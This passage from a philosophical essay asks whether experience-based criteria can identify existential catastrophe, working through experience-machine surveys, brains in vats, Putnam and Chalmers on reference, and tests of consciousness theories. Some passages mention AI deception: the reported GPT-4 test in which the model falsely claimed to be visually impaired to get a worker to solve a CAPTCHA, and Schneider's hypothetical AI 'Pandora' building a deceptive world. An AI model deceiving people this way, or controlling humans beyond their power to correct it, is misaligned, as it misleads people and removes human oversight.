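*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks this gap of about 40 points into three steps. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, while still asking students about their own lives, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added another 12. Giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality added the last 12. Only the last step tests status quo bias directly, so that bias may explain less than a third of the gap, although deciding for a stranger probably weakens it too. Weijers concluded that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

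### Friends, free gifts and reality itself

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that de Brigard's samples were small and unrepresentative, and that de Brigard had said too little about his procedure. Smith also argued that nobody filling in a survey can adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Defenders of the surveys reply that a calm judgement may be a better guide to value than a frightened one.

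A more specific objection was that leaving the machine in de Brigard's stories seems to mean losing everyone you know. Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries, and stressed that people who unplugged would have to start their lives again. In that version, 71% said they would stay connected, compared with 59% in de Brigard's closest equivalent. Some of the apparent preference for the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people.

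Weijers tested this in 2018. He asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a one-person machine, where they would meet only simulated versions of their friends, and 42% thought they should. He asked another 101 people the same question but told them that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could not be reached, and 68% thought they should accept. So for many people, much of the value of reality comes from being with family and friends. People who had recently felt depressed were also more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

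In Nozick's scenario and Weijers's variations on it, the machine offers more pleasure than life outside it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) argues that someone can choose the machine in such a case and still reject hedonism, if they think reality matters but enough pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more people preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. But the results also fit hedonism, because prison is less pleasant than life in Monaco.

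Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the Boris story so that both lives were equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The survey had no option for people who thought it made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. Cosker-Rowland replies that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and that only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying it made no difference.

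The result has another weakness, which critics call the freebie problem. If the two lives feel the same, choosing the real one doesn't mean giving up any good experiences. Someone who is 95% sure that only experience matters should still choose the real life, because there is a 5% chance that it is better and no chance that it is worse. So the survey suggests that few people are certain that reality has no value, but it can't measure how much value they think it has.

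De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion can explain people's reluctance. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment in them. This is good evidence that virtual experiences can matter to people, but Second Life users know the world is virtual and often meet real people in it, so it is weaker evidence about solitary deception.

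A person can also defend contact with reality without showing that it improves well-being. Suppose a woman wants to know what her grandfather did in the war, and someone offers her a more stirring story, with a drug that will make her believe it. She can refuse because she wants to know about her grandfather, whether or not she thinks the truth will make her life better. Other people may not share this concern, and they aren't obviously wrong. But if many people do care about what is real for its own sake, a criterion that ignores this leaves out something they want from the future.

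### When the machine holds everyone

When one person plugs into an experience machine, other people go on doing research, raising children and writing novels, but all of this stops if everyone plugs in. The case where everyone plugs in is therefore closer to what a criterion for existential catastrophe is used to judge, which is the value of a whole future.

Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a universal version, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure with no virtual world. Only 5.3% agreed that this would be a good future that we should desire to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the universal version may prompt moral judgements rather than judgements about well-being, and that people may imagine the bliss as boring or disgusting. The warning about moral judgements matters much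 less for defining existential catastrophe than for testing hedonism, because the definition has to cover whatever makes a future worth having. But Inglis's machine offers much less than Nozick's, so the result doesn't show what people would think of M.

Weijers's second survey suggests how humanity could arrive in M without anyone planning it. Someone who would stay out for the sake of her friends may enter once they have gone, and each person who enters gives others another reason to follow. Everyone could end up in a tank even if most people would have preferred that everyone stay out.

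*Consent.* Suppose the people in one version of M volunteered, and in another a government connected them while they slept. Most people would regard the second as far worse. In Nozick's 1989 version, volunteers forget that they chose, so both groups have the same experiences once connected. A complete record of experience would still include the volunteers' experience of deciding. But the government could begin its captives' programme with a false experience of volunteering, which would make the two records the same.

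*Reversibility.* The 1974 machine lets people out every two years, so humanity could regularly reconsider, and M would not be permanent unless people kept choosing it. The 1989 machine has no exit. This difference matters because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but experiences inside the two machines could be exactly the same. An exit helps only if people can judge the alternatives while they are out, and ten minutes in an unfamiliar world with no friends would be a poor basis for a decision.

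Nozick considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person seeing their own part of it. He finds it less objectionable than a solitary machine but still objectionable, because we want to share a world with others and want that world to be real. However, the shared machine would restore much of what M lacks. Two people who fell in love there would each love a real person, and a mathematician could prove a real theorem and explain it to real colleagues. People would be mistaken mainly about their surroundings, and whether they are mistaken even about those depends on what their words refer to inside the machine.

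Children born into the machine never agreed to it and have nothing to compare it with. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence in its favour, as with the adapted preferences of people who have never known anything better. Status quo bias would also incline them towards the machine, as it did de Brigard's students. If there were no children, M would end when the last occupant died, and humanity would have gone extinct painlessly, after a final century of very pleasant experiences. If the occupants lived in solitary tanks, someone or something outside would have to decide whether to create children.

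Nozick told his readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, and later gave the job to friendly aliens. This is a fair simplification when one person is choosing, but for a whole species it hides a loss of control, because the people inside can't repair a pump, notice an approaching asteroid or replace a maintenance system whose goals have changed. Even a strict hedonist has reason to object, since contact with reality helps keep the good experiences going. An experience-based criterion could also count this danger, if it covered the whole future and the planner predicted the breakdown. But if the machines never failed, their occupants' complete dependence on them would make no difference under this criterion.

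Another worry is that nobody would survive the change. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and the philosopher Ben Bramble argues that something like this might be literally true, because the machine might replace your consciousness with a different one when it erases your memory of entering. If so, M would begin with ten billion deaths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that survival is implicit in the scenario, but a planner couldn't simply assume it about a real machine.

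### The dystopia that people want

Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The EA Forum's article on dystopia sets out his three types, which differ in how many of their inhabitants want them.

An *undesired dystopia* is one that nobody wants. In an example the article takes from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each person obeys for fear of the others, so the system survives although every citizen hates it. An *enforced dystopia* is one that only some people want, such as the regime in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord called this possibility "a world in chains". An experience-based criterion can identify both kinds, because life in them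 is usually painful or frightening.

A *desired dystopia* is one that most people living in it want. In the article's example, which comes from Bostrom, people hand over more and more to digital minds until the world is full of intelligent activity but contains no consciousness. Its inhabitants might insist that they were conscious and that life was good. A report-based criterion that accepted this would pass this future. An experience-based criterion that required a minimum number of good lives would flag it, but only if somebody could tell that the inhabitants had no experiences.

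M is a harder case because its people are conscious and their lives feel good. Better measurement of experience would only confirm this. An enforced dystopia could also become a desired one if the regime connected its subjects to experience machines and erased their memory of being connected. They would no longer want to escape because they wouldn't know they were in a dystopia.

Someone who calls M a catastrophe can appeal to what its inhabitants want rather than to an outsider's taste. The man who thinks he has cured malaria wanted to save children, but he has saved none. The woman who thinks she has been happily married for forty years wanted someone to love her, but she is alone in a tank and nobody does. Many inhabitants would conclude, by their own standards, that the things they cared about most had never happened if they learned the truth. Everyone would share this failure for as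 long as the species lasted.

A person who denies that M is a catastrophe can answer that this regret never occurs. Nobody in M is lonely or disappointed, and no child is waiting for a malaria cure, since the children are in tanks too. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that we still feel something is missing because our desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. Real friends and real achievements usually make us happy, so we come to want them, and we go on wanting them even in an imaginary case where we don't need them to be happy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the full theory depends on unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist, but it accepts that pleasure may partly explain people's answers. The surveys support a similar caution, since the preference for reality shrinks when researchers change the wording, the person who has to choose, or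 what happens to the friends.

Even if Nozick is right, it follows only that reality has some value, and an existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of the future's value. Suppose future A is worth 100, of which 60 comes from how people's lives feel and 40 from real knowledge, achievement and love. M keeps the 60 but loses the 40, which is a terrible loss, but less than even the lower threshold of 50% that Greaves considers. If the machines also raised everyone's score from 7 to 10, and the value of experience rose in proportion, M would be worth about 86. M would count as a catastrophe at the 90% threshold only if experience contributed no more than a tenth of A's value. Nozick might have accepted so small a share, since he thought happiness was only a small part of the interesting story. But he doubted that anyone could estimate such percentages, and none of the surveys measures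 them.

Whether a future counts as a dystopia therefore depends on the moral theory. The EA Forum's article notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, might consider a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived as well as today's most privileged people, because a world designed for positive experience could contain much more happiness. Suppose people in tanks needed so little space and energy that the earth could support 200 billion of them, each at a score of 10. Their total would be 2,000 billion, compared with 70 billion in A. By the utilitarian's standard, a humanity that permanently refused the machines would have lost more than 96% of the happiness it could have had, and a planner that compared total experience would classify A as the catastrophe.

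## Brains in vats: when no experience could reveal the difference

A *brain in a vat* is kept alive and fed artificial signals, so that its experience matches that of a person in an ordinary world. Someone deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine knows what it is and has to judge whether the life it offers is good enough, but a brain in a vat doesn't know its situation and has no such choice to make. Philosophers mostly use the case to ask what people can know and what their words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives the usual sceptical version: if I know an everyday fact, such as that I have hands, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat; I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, so I don't know that I have hands.

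Suppose that humanity is living in flourishing future A when, one night, machines move everyone's brain into a vat. A computer connects all ten billion people to a shared simulation of the world they had been living in, so a woman who went to bed halfway through a quarrel with her brother resumes it with him at breakfast. Call this future V, and suppose the simulation is so good that everyone has exactly the experiences they would have had in A.

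Then e(V) = e(A), as with the experience machines, and no threshold can separate the two futures. Everyone scores 7 in both, so a rule that flags averages below 6 flags neither, and one that flags averages below 7.5 flags both.

The people in V could not find out by investigating, because every test they ran would end in an experience, such as the sight of a brain scan, and they would have the same experience in A. Let E be everything that anyone ever observes. By Bayes' rule,

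P(V | E) / P(A | E) = [P(V) / P(A)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | A)].

The last bracket is 1, since both futures lead to exactly these observations. If someone starts out thinking that A is 99 times as likely as V, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a lifetime of careful science.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that someone who sees a cube has the fact that they see it as evidence, and that a brain in a vat lacks this evidence however similar things seem to it. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* with a thought experiment. A reliable authority tells you that a drug is making half the world's population, chosen at random, hallucinate a normal-looking scene. You seem to see a cat, and you are in fact seeing normally. Chalmers thinks you should still be only 50% confident that the cat is there. This seems right, and it means that Peacocke's extra evidence would be of little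 use to anyone with serious reason to suspect that they are a brain in a vat.

A few philosophers go further and hold that experience itself depends on what is outside the head. If e(w) recorded "sees an oak" instead of "seems to see an oak", then e(V) would differ from e(A), and a criterion could distinguish them. But the planner would then have to find the oaks in its model of the world, which defining catastrophe by experience was supposed to make unnecessary.

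The planner's model of V contains the ten billion vats, but the criterion discards this information when it reduces w to e(w). So it also matters little whether we should worry about being in a simulation today. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doesn't take that possibility seriously, but someone can agree and still expect that a machine could one day build the vats.

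### Putnam's argument

A possible remedy is to check whether people's beliefs are true. The people in V believe that they live in houses and walk under trees, and apparently they do neither. But whether a belief is false depends on what it is about, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that being in a vat can change what a person's beliefs are about.

In an earlier thought experiment, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps resembles water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth say "water", the same things are going on in their heads. But Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids that people on their own planets have been calling "water".

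In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied this idea to a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat. Automatic machinery that arose by cosmic chance looks after it, so there are no builders from whom it could have picked up any words. With steps filled in from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, the argument runs as follows:

1. A speaker can refer to a kind of thing, such as trees, only through some causal contact with it or with things in terms of which the speaker can describe it.
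2. The brain has had no such contact with trees, brains or vats, or with anyone who has.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats. If it refers to anything, it is something like the vats in the brain's images, or the part of the program that produces those images.
4. In the brain's language, "I am a brain in a vat" would therefore be true only if the speaker were a brain-in-the-image in a vat-in-the-image. It isn't, so the sentence is false.
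5. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false by step 4. If I am not a brain in a vat, it is false anyway. So it is false whenever I say it.

I still have to drop the quotation marks to get from "my sentence 'I am a brain in a vat' is false" to the conclusion that I am not a brain in a vat. Anthony Brueckner objected that I can do this only if I already know that I speak English, since a brain in a vat speaks another language that sounds the same. David Christensen replied that dropping the quotation marks is valid in either language, and that I can know I am speaking my own language without knowing which of the two it is.

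Even if the argument succeeds, it is not very comforting. Nagel observed that a sceptic could rephrase the worry as "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Gary Ebbs doubts that anyone who accepts Putnam's account of reference can make sense of truths we cannot even think. The worry is easier to state about other people, because a planner that puts someone in a vat for life knows which truths that person will be unable to think.

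Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that someone who has always lived in a simulation could still truly think "I am envatted". He defines being envatted as having a mind that receives its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, an artificial computer simulation of a world. Names and words for natural kinds, such as "brain" and "water", depend on the speaker's surroundings for their reference, but more general words don't. A lifelong inhabitant could therefore understand the definition, even if her word "vat" didn't refer to vats outside the simulation.

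### "Humanity is safe"

Suppose a lifelong inhabitant says "humanity is safe", and her reason is that no asteroid is on its way. If Putnam is right about reference, her word "asteroid" refers to whatever in the simulation she has been calling asteroids, and she has no word for real ones. Her reason is therefore true if none of the things she calls asteroids is approaching, even if a real asteroid is an hour away from the building that houses the vats.

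If she says "we are safe", she is wrong, because "we" refers to the speakers, whatever they are made of and wherever they are, and the impact will kill them. "Humanity" might refer either to the species whose simulated bodies she sees around her, which no simulated asteroid threatens, or to people like herself, who are about to die. A planner that read her sentence as if it were in the planner's own language could conclude that the vats are safe.

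A sentence would mean something different to a brain recently moved to a vat than to one that had always been in a vat. According to the encyclopedia, if someone moved your brain to a vat last night, your thoughts would keep their old contents for at least several days and perhaps much longer. "I have hands" would still be about real hands, so it would be false. "No asteroid is coming" would still be about real asteroids, so the asteroid above the building would make it false too.

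Chalmers describes a man whom scientists connected to a simulation yesterday. He now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas, but he is in a laboratory in Tucson, so his belief that he is in a casino is false. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney and that the oceans contain water, are still true.

This leads to an odd result for a criterion that flags futures in which most people's beliefs about their surroundings are false. The criterion flags V at first. Over the years, people's words come to refer to the simulated things they deal with every day, so the same beliefs gradually become true and the criterion stops flagging V. A planner could therefore satisfy it just by waiting, even though nothing about the vats has improved. If the criterion covered the whole future, it would count a few decades of false belief followed by a long period of true belief.

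Putnam's argument also cannot rule out that the inhabitants were recently transferred to vats. Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, accepts that it can show at most that I have not always been in a vat, although he denies that this gives the sceptic much support. Some philosophers, including Thorpe, rule out a recent transfer because present-day medicine could not perform one. That is a good reason today, but would not be in a future where machines had the necessary technology.

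### A world made of computation

Chalmers once thought it obvious that brains in vats have massively false beliefs. He now argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. To believe that I have always been in one, he says, is to believe three things about reality:

- Computation underlies the physics of the world I perceive.
- Beings outside that world's space and time created it.
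- My mind is also outside it and exchanges signals with it.

Chalmers takes these claims one at a time. If physicists discovered a level of bits beneath quarks, there would still be chairs, just as there were after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Many religious people believe that a being outside space and time made the world, and they don't infer that they have no hands. Descartes thought his mind was outside physical space, but he could still go for a walk. Chalmers argues that if none of the claims makes everyday beliefs false, the combination doesn't either. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, is bald in his pod, but when he thinks "I have hair" inside the simulation, he is right, because his word "hair" refers to simulated hair.

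Some of our beliefs would be false. Gaultier (2023) collects Chalmers's examples, including the beliefs that quarks are the bottom level of reality, that our universe is the ultimate one, and that flowers are not digital. Most people could give these up without much distress.

Chalmers's conclusion resembles Putnam's, but he doesn't base it on a theory of reference. He points out that causal contact may be necessary for reference but not sufficient. Chemists who talked about phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escapes from burning things, had plenty of causal contact with fires, yet their word referred to nothing.

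Chalmers answers the objection that a simulated storm is not a storm by arguing that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also turn out to be the level beneath physics. If scientists discovered such a level, they would not conclude that storms were unreal, whatever hardware was running it and whatever its makers had intended. He does require the computation to cause people's experiences in the right way, so a simulated storm that nobody is connected to is only a simulation.

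Terence Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties such as distance, and that nothing inside the computer has them in the way the inhabitants believe. Chalmers replies that modern physics has already shown that space is not absolute and Euclidean, even though it appears that way to us. Yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall, because "six feet" refers to whatever plays the role of that distance in our world.

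Peacocke doubts that playing the role is enough. He imagines a flat world in which sounds affect one another only when they are close in pitch, so that pitch behaves in some ways like a third dimension without being one. Chalmers answers that if pitch also caused our experiences of the third dimension, we would say we had discovered what that dimension was made of. He concedes that the answer is less clear if pitch plays no part in experience. So his defence works best for people connected to a simulation, who are the people an experience-based criterion is about.

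Grace Helton argues that other people's minds are a bigger problem. Chalmers can explain how a simulation contains tables, because being a table is a matter of structure, but he does not think the same is true of consciousness. He agrees with Helton that a world in which nobody else is conscious would be very bad. In V the quarrelling brother is a real person in a vat of his own. But a planner could give everyone a private simulation full of convincing figures who are not conscious, without changing e(w). Chalmers thinks that "friend", unlike "hair", means the same inside a simulation as outside it, so a change of reference would not make "I have friends" true.

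### Three people at a window

We can compare these views by asking whether "there is an oak outside my window" is true when each of three different people in vats says it while looking at a simulated oak.

| Who says it | Putnam's account of reference | Chalmers | Horgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has always been in a vat | True if "oak" refers to simulated oaks | True, and the oak is made of bits | False |
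| Someone moved to a vat last night | False, since "oak" still refers to real oaks | False, for the same reason | False |
| Someone born in a vat to parents who grew up outside | Depends on where her word "oak" gets its reference | Probably true | False |

The daughter in the last row is the hardest case. She has never touched an oak, but her mother climbed them, and people can refer to things they have never encountered by using words learned from other speakers, as people today do with Aristotle. If she learned "oak" and "vat" this way, step 2 of Putnam's argument doesn't apply to her. She can then think, correctly, that she is in a vat, but her sentence about the oak would be false.

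She also learned the word "oak" while her parents pointed at simulated trees, and the way a person uses a word can change what it refers to. Pryor, in *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, gives the example of a child who mixes up two names and grows up calling his friend Takeshi "Jiro", which is really the name of Takeshi's uncle. Eventually, "Jiro" plausibly means Takeshi when he says it. In the same way, the daughter's "oak" may have come to mean the simulated tree. In that case, if she and her mother both called the same simulated tree an oak, only the daughter would be right.

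Chalmers holds that a person's idea of reality is anchored to the world where they have lived most of their life, which also suggests that the daughter is right about her surroundings. She would be wrong about some of their history, for example if she believes that the oak is 300 years old, because the simulation began when her parents entered it. Her belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo may be true, if her use of the name traces back through her parents and their teachers to the real Napoleon.

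All three people could have the same experiences at the window. A criterion that depends on the truth of their beliefs might still distinguish between them, but then whether a future counts as a catastrophe would depend on an unsettled question in the philosophy of language. The answer also seems unlikely to matter so much, since few people would think the vats stop being a catastrophe when the word "oak" changes its reference.

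### Deception and dependence

People might object to V because its inhabitants are deceived, or because they depend completely on whoever runs the vats. Pryor concludes that dependence is the worse of the two in *The Matrix*, where machines keep humanity in pods as a source of energy. Physicists in the film's simulation are probably wrong about the basic laws of nature, but most people could live with that, and the friends people have there are mostly real people in other pods. Pryor is troubled that the machines hold the simulation at the end of the 20th century and presumably reset it from time to time, which would prevent any social change from lasting. The machines would also have reason to sabotage anyone inside who came close to building an artificial intelligence.

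Pryor adds that "political freedom" plausibly means the same inside the simulation as outside. The inhabitants want to be in charge of their own lives, and no simulated substitute would satisfy them, so they lack something they care about even if their beliefs about trees are all true. Chalmers acknowledges that people in a simulation may have much less control than they think, and says the same would be true in an ordinary world with an interfering god. This is a fair defence of his claim that simulated worlds are real, but it doesn't make the loss of control less serious.

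Deception and dependence can occur separately. The hero of *The Truman Show*, who grows up on a television set among actors, is deceived about nearly everyone he knows, but he eventually finds a door and leaves. If the keepers of the vats told everyone the truth, people would no longer be deceived but would be just as dependent as before. The truth would also frighten many people and lower their scores, so a criterion based on experience might count the situation as a catastrophe if the keepers were honest but not if they kept the secret, just as it might not count a painless extinction.

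In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider argues that Chalmers dismisses deception too quickly. She imagines a superintelligent AI, Pandora, that builds a simulated world to fool its inhabitants. Pandora gives this world laws of nature quite unlike the real ones, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills it with deceptive AIs. Schneider accepts that the world is real in Chalmers's sense, since its objects exist and consist of bits. She still calls it illusory because its architect meant to distort and deceive on a large scale. A climate model is also a simulation, but its makers are trying to represent the climate accurately.

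Her example is convincing about some of the inhabitants' beliefs. Their history and religion are false, and anyone who takes one of Pandora's AIs for a human friend is mistaken. The strange laws of nature are less clearly a deception. If physicists inside accurately describe how things behave around them, their theory is true of the world they are talking about, even though Pandora's own world works differently. They are mistaken only if they think those laws hold everywhere.

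Schneider's test also depends on the architect's purpose. Two simulations could be identical bit for bit, even if one architect meant to deceive and the other made honest mistakes. The inhabitants of both would have the same experiences and equally accurate beliefs. The architect's motive still matters to them, because an architect who wants to fool them is worse to depend on.

Schneider thinks there is a real chance that we live in an illusory world, though perhaps less than 10%. She assumes that we are probably in a simulation, but the simulation argument doesn't establish that. Bostrom's *Why Make a Matrix?* concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will almost certainly go extinct before it is technologically mature, almost no mature civilisation wants to build such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. Schneider's reasons for expecting deception apply to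 future vats whether or not we are in a simulation. She points out that the builder of a whole world would probably be an AI, and that AI systems already deceive people. In one safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a visually impaired human to get a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out.

Dependence can amount to an existential catastrophe even if the deception does no harm. Suppose that, outside the vats, humanity would face a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year and so could expect to last about a million years. Inside, each year is just as good, but humanity also faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the keepers will switch everything off, so it can expect to last only about 9,900 years. If value is proportional to time, the move into the vats destroys 99% of the future's expected value on the first night, before anyone has come to harm. To keep the loss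 below Greaves's 90% threshold, the yearly chance of a shutdown must be below about 1 in 111,000.

A planner could account for this risk by predicting many possible futures and checking how often the experiences in them end early. The estimate would depend on what the planner expected the keepers to do. If the planner were itself the keeper, it would be forecasting its own behaviour, and it might well predict that it would run the vats faithfully for a million years. The plan would then pass, and if the forecast were wrong, the people in the vats could do nothing about it.

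## What happens when the theory of experience is revised

With experience machines and vats, it was clear what people experienced, and the difficulty was that the same experiences could occur in very different worlds. A planner would have to work out what people experience from its model of the world, and for that it needs a theory linking physical events to experiences. If T is that theory, the record of experience in a future w is really e_T(w), and the criterion becomes

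K(w) = f(e_T(w)).

Replacing T can change whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe, even if the future itself is the same. The argument for defining catastrophe by experience was that any new physics must account for what people observe. That requirement doesn't rule out revising T, because two theories of consciousness can agree about everything people say and do and still disagree about who is having experiences.

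A new theory could change which physical systems count as having experiences. It could instead change only what counts as a good or bad experience. It could also imply that experience, as people ordinarily think of it, does not exist.

### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists are far from agreeing on T. *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* (Bayne, 2025) reports that a 2022 review by Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain. A broader count in 2024 found more than 200. Two of the most prominent theories are global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory.

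Suppose you are reading in a café and ignoring the conversation behind you, until someone mentions your name. According to workspace theory, specialised parts of your brain have been processing the conversation unconsciously. Your name then wins a competition for attention, and the brain broadcasts it across a network that links higher sensory areas, the parietal cortex and especially the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Researchers call this sudden amplification of the signal "ignition". After ignition, you can remember the name, talk about it or turn round.

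Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical network's ability to influence itself as a whole. It measures this ability with Φ (phi), which is roughly how much of that influence would disappear if you cut the network at its weakest point. A camera sensor with a million separate light detectors records a great deal of information, but its Φ is zero because cutting it in half would make no difference to any detector. Proponents expect Φ to be highest in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex.

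According to *Illuminating consciousness*, integrated information theory is meant to explain why any physical system has experiences, whereas workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report. Using workspace theory as T therefore requires the further assumption that wherever information is available for report, someone is experiencing it.

The same design feature can make a system look more conscious under one theory and less conscious under another. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes simple artificial agents, some of which had to pass information through a workspace, as global workspace theory requires. Those agents scored lower than the others on a measure of complexity inspired by integrated information theory, though the measure is only a rough substitute for Φ.

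### The 2025 test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a direct test of the two theories. Proponents of both agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing before anyone collected data. Teams with no stake in either theory then ran the experiments.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture showed its subject from the front, left or right, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to watch for particular targets, so some types of picture mattered to the task in one block but not in another. This helped separate the brain activity of seeing a picture from that of doing the task. The team measured blood flow in 120 people and magnetic fields in 102,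 and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The back of the cortex held both the type of picture and its orientation, as predicted | The prefrontal cortex held the type, but showed little or no sign of orientation |
| How does it maintain this over time? | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but information about orientation faded | The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared, but not when it disappeared |
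| Which areas synchronise? | Synchrony within the back of the cortex was brief, when the theory predicted that it would last | The agreed measure did not show the predicted link with the prefrontal cortex, but an exploratory one did |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second ignition. When a blank screen replaces a picture, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of the picture. The analysis was able to detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes elsewhere.

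Integrated information theory's most direct failure was the absence of the lasting synchrony it predicted. Poor coverage may partly explain this, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's success on duration was modest, because only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the picture lasted.

These results concern where and when consciousness-related activity occurs in human brains. Ferrante and colleagues point out that each theory also has a mathematical or computational core that current methods can hardly test, and that its proponents could keep that core and propose a different location for the activity. A criterion for existential catastrophe depends mostly on the core. A computer has no prefrontal cortex, so knowing whether ignition happens there in humans doesn't tell us whether a computer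 could be conscious.

### The dispute since then

In 2023, after the team first presented results in public but before the paper came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The paper did not settle the dispute. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace proponents have published their own reading of the data. Seth told SciTechDaily, in *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, that it was clear that "no single experiment would decisively refute either theory".

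Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that two senior neuroscientists, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, went further in *Neuron* in October 2026. They complained that the core claims of theories of consciousness are often too vague to refute, because proponents can reinterpret almost any negative finding as a problem of implementation.

*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) describes a one-way ratchet in which proponents credit their whole theory when a prediction succeeds but blame an electrode or a statistical method when it fails. Chis-Ciure proposes that a successful prediction should support only the parts of a theory that its failure would have counted against, and that researchers should record those parts before they see the data. In the synchrony test, failure could count only against where integrated information theory locates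 experience in the brain, so success would have supported that location and not the theory's mathematics. The rule is sensible, and it implies that the 2025 test gives a planner almost no guidance about minds in computers.

Research in 2026 has widened the range of options more than narrowed it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of integrated information theory's prediction that differences in connections can distort perceived space even where neurons are inactive. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), an article in The Transmitter, traces the field's impasse to its assumption that waking life is a stream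 of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, e_T(w) may need a different format as well as different entries.

### Everyone is copied into computers

Suppose humanity is living in flourishing future A when machines scan every brain in complete detail. They run each scan as a program on ordinary computers, connect the programs to a shared simulated world, and discard the bodies. Call this future U. It resembles the vat scenario, except that no living brain remains. Each program reproduces every step of the original brain's processing, so a woman's copy argues with her brother's copy exactly as she would have argued with him. On the yearly census, all ten billion copies rate their lives at 7, as the people in A would have.

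*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state depends on what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist who accepts workspace theory will find the same competition and broadcasting in the copies as in the brains, so e_T(U) = e_T(A).

Integrated information theory gives a very different result. Its measure, Φ, depends on how the parts of the hardware physically affect one another, not on the program they run. On this theory, an ordinary processor consists of small circuits with little integration between them, so it has nothing like a person's experience even when it runs a perfect copy of a person. Under this theory, there is no human experience after the copying, just as there is none after painless extinction in future B. A criterion based on human experience must therefore treat U exactly like A under one theory and exactly like B under the other.

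The verdict under integrated information theory could change if engineers built computers whose physical connections resembled a brain's. Two data centres could then run the same programs and produce the same census, although only one contained conscious beings.

Both views have support among researchers. Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, the originator of integrated information theory, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI based on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious. Seth had argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that the *Nature* article counts every function a machine can perform as mere intelligence, which rules out machine consciousness by definition. He considers it an empirical question which functions need biology, and thinks computers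 might one day reproduce even those. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 70% expected conscious AI by 2100. The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks both camps go far beyond the evidence, according to SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*.

Suppose, then, that a planner gives functionalism a probability of 0.6 and integrated information theory 0.4. These numbers are invented and leave out every other theory. Let A be worth 100 and extinction 0. The expected value of U is

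0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

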